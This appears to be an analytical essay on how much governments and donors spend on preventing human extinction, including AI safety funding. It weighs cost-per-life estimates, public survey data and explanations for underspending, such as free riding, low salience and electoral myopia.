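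### Cheaper ways to save lives

Charities that fight malaria and similar diseases can save a life in a poor country for about $5,000, which is a serious objection to any argument based on valuing a life at $10 million. In response to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a summary of Jones's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader argued that the same money would save far more lives through global health programmes, and with much more certainty.

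The $10 million is the most that Americans would pay to avert one expected death among themselves, not an estimate of what it would cost to save a life by preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley's other figures imply a much lower cost. If spending $400 billion lowers the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million expected lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. On their best estimate, a reduction of 0.5 points, the cost is $16,000 each.

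| Way of spending the money | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|
| Jones's limit, for American lives only | $10,000,000 |
| Catastrophe prevention, cautious estimate, all lives | $80,000 |
| Catastrophe prevention, best estimate, all lives | $16,000 |
| The most cost-effective health charities | $5,000 |

So the health charities still save more present lives per dollar, by a factor of 3 to 16 rather than 2,000. To match them, the $400 billion would have to reduce risk by 1.6 percentage points, almost all of the 1.85 points that Shulman and Thornley estimate. Someone who wants to save as many present lives as possible should therefore give to the charities first.

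But they could not use $400 billion at $5,000 per life. That would mean saving 80 million lives, or 8 million a year, while malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year. The cheapest opportunities would run out long before the money did. The averages for catastrophe prevention also combine very different measures, and the best may cost much less than $16,000 per life.

Impatient_Longtermist accepted the reader's point but replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who already use such figures to protect their own citizens. Governments do generally work this way. The United States spends far more than $5,000 to prevent a death on its own roads, so a programme that saves lives more cheaply than road safety does is an improvement by the government's own standards, even if malaria nets would do more good.

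### Why Shulman and Thornley leave out the far future

Many philosophers who worry about extinction are longtermists, who think that making humanity's distant future go well is especially important. Their best-known argument, like Parfit's, depends on the loss of all the people who would never exist if humanity went extinct. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments should not base policy on this argument.

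One reason is that many voters reject the premise. Another is that it would justify too much spending. If we use Bostrom's estimate of the number of future people and value each life at $7 million, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth $70 trillion, more than twice what the United States produces in a year. A government that accepted this might pay scientists not to develop technologies that carry even a very small danger. It would also have to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would soon remove it.

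Shulman and Thornley also think such a government would not make humanity much safer than one that followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The most effective measures would already have passed the ordinary test, and each further measure has less danger left to remove. In their example, a new germ has a 10 percent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 percent chance of ending civilization, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories halve the chance that it spreads, and better monitoring halves the chance that it ends civilization if it does. Either measure alone reduces the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other reduces it by only another 0.25.

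This reasoning is sound for measures that guard against the same danger, but it does not show how much danger would remain after governments had funded every measure that passes the test. The claim that a longtermist policy would add little rests on the authors' judgment.

Their policy would leave three kinds of work without money, at least at first:

- Refuges, where a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. They would save too few of the people alive today to pass the test, though they might save humanity.
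- Measures that cost too much for the lives they save, such as paying other countries to let the United States monitor their water for new germs.
- Measures that are worth the cost only if countries share it. A $1 trillion programme that removed 0.1 points of risk would fail the test for the United States alone, but pass it for a group of countries.

Shulman and Thornley would allow the government to fund refuges if voters were willing to pay for them. Cost-benefit analysis can include what people would pay to support causes they believe in, and it sometimes does this for wilderness they will never visit. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to protect the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade people to offer more, but in Shulman and Thornley's view they should not lobby, even in private, for more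 than the public is willing to pay. If they did, people who suspected them of wanting to sacrifice the present for the future would have good reason to keep them out of government.

### Is AI safety underfunded a thousandfold?

The title of Impatient_Longtermist's post refers to three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000. The post compares $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, given as Jones's range of 1 to 8 percent of US GDP, with just over $100 million of world spending on AI safety in 2024. It concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. (Eight percent of GDP is really about $2.3 trillion, which would make the upper figure 23,000.)

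The $100 million figure is out of date, and it was too low even for the year it covered, when Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million. Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, made the estimate from grant databases, according to *Future-proofing*, a *New York Times* article reprinted by DT Next. Donors and governments will probably spend about $1.3 billion in 2026. One percent of GDP is only about 240 times that amount, and only the higher figures in Jones's range would still be more than 1,000 times as large.

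The other half of the comparison is much less certain. The table uses Jones's model with consistent units and varies only the risk and how effective spending is. The last row assumes that spending on AI safety is about as effective as Shulman and Thornley think their measures would be.

| Chance of extinction | Effect of spending | Best US spending per year | Compared with $1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
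| 1% | A year's GDP removes half of the removable risk | Nothing | – |
| 5% | A year's GDP removes half of the removable risk | $2.6 trillion | 2,000 times |
| 1% | $400 billion removes a fifth of the removable risk | $400 billion | 300 times |

With the risk fixed at 1 percent, justified spending ranges from nothing to $400 billion a year, depending only on how much a dollar is assumed to reduce the risk. That assumption matters most to the claim of a thousandfold shortfall and has the least evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley's list includes at most $10 billion of AI safety work over a decade, or $1 billion a year, which is less than donors and governments already spend. Nearly 94 percent of the itemized cost is for defence against pandemics.

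More money could do harm. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* pointed out that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of increasing that risk, and feared that suddenly spending $100 billion a year would make the world less safe. Jones's model excludes this possibility by assuming that every dollar lowers the risk at least slightly.

The best long-run level of spending may also be very different from the best level next year. Coefficient Giving already finds people scarcer than promising projects, and no field could usefully spend 300 times its current budget within a few years. A funder could learn more about what extra spending achieves by doubling the budget and measuring the results than by refining any of these models.

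## How far spending falls short of what people say they want, and why

The median American in Coleman and colleagues' 2022 survey thought 2 percent of world income went to reducing the risk of extinction and wanted the share to be 11 percent. World output will be about $128 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), so 11 percent would be about $14 trillion a year. Actual spending is between $3 billion and $60 billion, depending on what counts.

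| | Share of world output | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| What the median respondent wanted | 11% | $14 trillion |
| What the median respondent thought the world spends | 2% | $2.6 trillion |
| Actual spending, broad count | 0.05% | $60 billion |
| Actual spending, strict count | 0.002% | $3 billion |

The broad count covers biosecurity, nuclear risk, asteroids and AI, though most of the biosecurity money goes to ordinary disease. The strict count includes the $1.3 billion for AI safety, about $1 billion for preventing a great-power nuclear war, and a few hundred million for asteroids and the worst pandemics. The strict count is probably too low, because nobody has separated out what governments spend on outbreaks that could kill billions. People wanted spending to be about 230 times the broad count and 4,700 times the strict one.

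The means are higher still. On average, respondents thought the world spent 7.3 percent and wanted it to spend 23.1 percent. Spending 23.1 percent would now take almost $30 trillion a year, nearly as much as the United States produces.

### Can the percentages be trusted?

Few respondents can have meant $14 trillion as a literal budget. It is slightly more than the world spends on health care, which takes roughly a tenth of its income, and a similar sample ranked healthcare first and preventing extinction sixth.

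People are bad at estimating budget shares, and foreign aid is the best-known example. In a 2010 WorldPublicOpinion.org poll, the median American thought that aid took up 25 percent of the federal budget and said that 10 percent would be appropriate. The true figure was about 1 percent. The 10 percent for aid is close to the 11 percent for preventing extinction, even though the latter is a share of world income and therefore a far larger sum. People may write down about a tenth whenever a cause seems important.

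The foreign aid poll also shows that such answers can be read in two ways. Respondents may want a certain level of spending or a certain change from the current level. Americans wanted ten times as much aid as their government gave if they meant the level, but a 60 percent cut if they meant the change. For preventing extinction, both readings imply more spending, but very different amounts. A level of 11 percent means $14 trillion, whereas multiplying actual spending by 5.5 (the ratio of the two medians) gives $330 billion on the broad count and $17 billion on the strict one.

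When the health research group KFF told Americans that foreign aid was only about 1 percent of the federal budget, the share who thought the country spent too much on it fell by about half. So at least some people's views depend on how much they think is spent. Nobody seems to have tested whether telling people how much is spent on preventing human extinction would also change their views.

Respondents may have been closer to right about current spending than the table suggests. As Coleman and colleagues describe the question, it let people decide what counts. The world invests more than $2 trillion a year in limiting and adapting to climate change, and anyone who included that would have been nearly right to answer 2 percent. With that investment included, the desired 11 percent would be about seven times actual spending.

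The 2018 survey of 395 Americans about the likelihood of extinction also asked how much the government prioritizes preventing human extinction and how much it should. Participants answered on a slider from 0, meaning the government devotes no resources to it, to 10, meaning it is the government's number one priority. The median answer was 2.5 for how much the government does prioritize it and 6.2 for how much it should.

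Only 36 of the 395 people (9 percent) thought reducing extinction risk should be a 10 on the slider, although 63 percent of the 2022 sample agreed that it should be the "very highest priority". A slider lets people rate something as important without putting it first. But the scale didn't clearly separate money from priority, since its bottom label mentioned resources and its top label didn't. In interviews before the survey, some people had said that preventing extinction should be a strategic priority but didn't need a large share of the budget. The survey also didn't ask about any other goals, so the same people might have wanted education to move up just as far.

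Together, the two surveys are fairly good evidence that the typical American wants more done than she thinks is being done, but almost no evidence of how much more.

### Do people think enough is already being done?

Someone who believes the world spends $2.6 trillion a year on preventing extinction has less reason to complain than someone who knows it spends at most $60 billion. Overestimating the spending could therefore keep public demand for an increase low.

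Overestimating current spending cannot be the main reason for the shortfall, because respondents wanted far more spent than even their inflated estimate. The 2018 participants did not seem reassured either, since their most common answer about what the government does was zero, which 52 of them chose.

### Leaving it to other countries

Prevention is a public good, so each country can hope that others will pay for it. Schubert and colleagues, citing earlier work, mention this as a reason for underinvestment but do not test it.

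Suppose a $10 billion programme would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. It would save an expected 8,000 lives, about 340 of them American. At $10 million each, those 340 lives are worth $3.4 billion to the United States, which is less than the programme costs. If people elsewhere value their own lives at an average of $2 million, the programme is worth almost $19 billion to the world as a whole, but no single country would gain enough to pay for it alone.

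This explanation fits the survey results well. Coleman and colleagues asked about a share of world income, so respondents were in effect setting a rule for everybody, like the players who voted on how much to take from a common pool. A government deciding its own budget has no assurance that other governments will pay their share. So people could sincerely want the world to spend more while each government sensibly limits its own spending.

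However, large countries sometimes provide public goods by themselves. The United States spends about $300 million a year on asteroid defence that protects everyone. If Shulman and Thornley are right that the American lives saved would be enough to justify spending $400 billion on prevention, free riding can't explain why the US government doesn't spend it. Free riding also can't explain why some risks get so much more money than others. Limiting climate change is a public good too, and it attracts over 30 times as much money as the broad count of spending on all the other risks, although much of the climate money is investment that earns a return.

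### Events without a precedent

People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples of it, and human extinction has never happened. Schubert and colleagues cite an argument that this habit leads people to neglect new kinds of risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025) add in *The Paradox of Doom* that researchers and policymakers often dismiss a danger as speculative because it has never happened. That reasoning would sound just as convincing if the danger were great, because only a species that has survived so far can reason this way.

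Extinction seems remote to people when they choose the date themselves. Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 3.1 percent of participants gave a time frame of 100 years or less. In two studies that Schubert and colleagues cite, a slight majority did not think humanity would go extinct at all, and most of the others expected it to take at least 500 years. These answers are compatible with the usual estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction in the next century, because a person can expect something to happen much later and still give it a small chance of happening soon. But they suggest that many people consider extinction in their grandchildren's lifetimes only when a researcher brings it up.

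Recent budgets don't fit this explanation well. Covid gave everyone a vivid example of a pandemic, yet Congress did not grant the large sum that the Biden administration requested for biosecurity in 2022. Spending on AI safety grew about ninefold between 2023 and 2026, though there had been no AI catastrophe on the scale of Covid.

### Elections and attention

If the chance of extinction is 5 percent over a century and the same every year, it is about 0.2 percent during a four-year presidential term. A president who cut that risk by a tenth would lower it by about 1 in 5,000, and no voter would be able to see the difference.

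Voters seem to undervalue prevention of more ordinary disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. This is good evidence that elections discourage prevention. The problem should be worse for extinction, since floods and storms at least happen often enough for voters to learn from them.

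Private donors don't face elections, yet they also gave very little until recently. Total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. If elections were the main obstacle, governments without competitive elections should spend more, but China and Russia publish too little about their spending for anyone to check.

Politicians also gain little from an issue few voters have in mind, such as AI in the 2026 midterms. The person who ran the 2018 survey suggested that people may neglect extinction because it doesn't occur to them, even though they consider it important when asked.

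Low salience is an obstacle to large new programmes, but it doesn't prevent all spending. The United States budgets $2.37 billion a year for nuclear nonproliferation and counterterrorism, which hardly any voters follow. The other causes may also contribute to low salience, since people have little occasion to think about an unprecedented danger that politicians rarely mention.

### Can greater danger make people less willing to act?

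One possible explanation comes from Growiec and Prettner's economic model, in which people who come to believe that extinction is more likely become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

The model starts from the idea that people prefer to consume now partly because they may not be alive later. In each period there is a chance *M* that humanity goes extinct. If it doesn't, each person has a chance *m* of dying anyway. Someone who cares only about herself gives the satisfaction from consumption *t* periods from now a weight of

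(1 − *M*)^*t* × (1 − *m*)^*t*

It makes no difference to her whether she dies alone or with everyone else. Someone who cares just as much about her descendants gives it a weight of

(1 − *M*)^*t* × (1 − *m*)^*t* × (1 + *b*)^*t*

where *b* is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, (1 − *m*) × (1 + *b*) equals 1, and only (1 − *M*)^*t* is left. Her own death no longer makes her impatient because her descendants will enjoy whatever she leaves them. The chance of extinction still does, because it would leave nobody to enjoy it.

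The table shows how much a benefit 50 years away counts, as a percentage of the same benefit today, for a person with a 1 percent chance of dying each year.

| Chance of extinction each year | Cares only about herself (%) | Cares equally about descendants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 100 |
| 0.05% (5% per century) | 59 | 98 |
| 1% (63% per century) | 37 | 61 |

Growiec and Prettner also analyze the case of a "selfish gene". A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so births only partly offset the loss when the parent dies. The chance of extinction still reduces the weight given to the future by its full amount.

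Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging the danger could be counterproductive. People who expect the world to end have less reason to save, build or study, and on this view less reason to pay for safety too. But they may still support a measure if they believe it will lower the risk, according to Growiec and Prettner.

That exception is broad, because nobody would propose a prevention programme without expecting it to lower the risk. The model implies that whether a greater danger then gives people more reason to pay depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose Dana cares equally about her descendants and the danger never changes. At 1 percent a year, humanity can expect about 100 more years, so removing one year's danger has a 1 in 100 chance of saving 100 years. At 0.05 percent a year, it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving 2,000 years. The expected gain is one year in both cases,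 so a danger 20 times greater gives Dana no more reason to pay.

Now suppose the danger lasts only one year, after which humanity can expect another 2,000 years. Removing a 1 percent danger saves 20 expected years, and removing a 0.05 percent danger saves one. The philosopher David Thorstad argues similarly in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that a high level of risk strengthens the case for prevention only if the risk will later fall. Jones's model has a single dangerous period, which is why the best level of spending in it usually rises with the risk.

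Growiec and Prettner present no data on whether people become less willing to prevent extinction when they think it is more likely. In the 2018 survey, participants who thought extinction within 100 years was more likely tended to want the government to give preventing it a higher priority, which weakly suggests the opposite. The correlation was only 0.18, so their probability estimates accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in the priority they chose.

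The effect is also too small to explain today's budgets. A 5 percent risk per century makes people discount the future by an extra 0.05 percent a year, while macroeconomic models typically use a discount rate of around 5 percent. Growiec and Prettner also say that politicians act as if the risk were close to zero, in which case it cannot be making them impatient. Their model is more useful as a warning that publicizing the danger may not be enough, and that campaigners also need to persuade people that a particular measure would work.

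### Doubts about what more money would achieve

The gap might be justified, because people could want extinction prevented while governments reasonably doubt that spending more would prevent it. The survey question didn't specify what 11 percent of world income would buy, but a finance ministry has to pay for particular programmes and find people to run them. AI safety is already short of staff, and a bigger budget wouldn't settle the disagreement that leaves the Biological Weapons Convention without inspectors.

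Members of the public may have similar doubts. Most people in Coleman and colleagues' survey thought the risk could be reduced, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not ask whether the effect would be too small to justify heavy spending.

These doubts are a strong objection to spending $14 trillion but a much weaker one to spending $17 billion, which is 5.5 times the strict count. Some areas could clearly use more money now, including nuclear risk, where a recent round of grants covered only a small part of the funding requested in the promising proposals.

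### Whose priorities should decide?

Cremer and Kemp object to letting the field's specialists set the priorities. They argue that the field's most influential work depends on three uncommon beliefs: that people should use technology to become something better than human, that the best future is the one with the most total well-being, and that effects on the distant future can matter more than anything happening now. These beliefs lead to a definition of existential catastrophe that would include humanity living fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. They doubt that many people would agree with that definition.

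Cremer and Kemp have little direct evidence for this. They cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90 percent of respondents were men. Neither survey measures what the public believes, and they call for more research on that. Better support comes from Schubert and colleagues, who found that only about a fifth of the public judged extinction uniquely bad without prompting.

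They also distrust expected value when probabilities are tiny and uncertain. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to be a wizard and promises someone at least a quadrillion happy days in return for their wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but if the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Cremer and Kemp think arguments about vast future populations can mislead funders in the same way, and suggest ignoring risks below some threshold of plausibility.

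More spending could even do harm if it paid for the wrong things. Cremer and Kemp point out that governments have used earlier threats to justify secrecy and emergency powers, and they fear that the threat of extinction could be used to justify mass surveillance. They want citizens' assemblies to debate the field's proposals and a wider public to approve them. They argue that diverse groups can solve problems better than more uniform groups of abler people. They also argue that those who bear a risk should decide whether to take it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* made a similar argument about physics experiments that might conceivably destroy the Earth, where the scientists consulted were applying their own standards of acceptable risk.

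Someone could accept everything Cremer and Kemp say about the field's values and still think that governments spend too little. Cremer and Kemp themselves consider the study of catastrophic risks vital, and they say that citizens often become more concerned and more willing to act after deliberating. The gap between public wishes and actual spending also doesn't depend on the values they criticize, since Coleman and colleagues asked ordinary people about extinction, not about the loss of a technological utopia. Shulman and Thornley's case for more spending leaves out the distant future too.

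Longtermists can reply that an assembly represents only people alive now, while those with the most to lose from extinction have no vote, though specialists have no mandate to speak for future people either. A more practical worry is that an assembly might reject projects that will probably fail but could achieve a great deal, and would overlook causes few people have heard of. It could avoid some of these problems by setting broad priorities and leaving individual grants to specialists.

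It is also unclear whether deliberation would make people more concerned about extinction. Cremer and Kemp's main example is citizens' assemblies on climate change, where the harm is already visible and scientists largely agree about the cause. Experts and superforecasters who debated extinction for four months hardly changed one another's minds. A large donor could test the effect of deliberation by briefing a random group of citizens, asking them to divide part of its budget between existential risks and other causes, and comparing their choices with its staff's.
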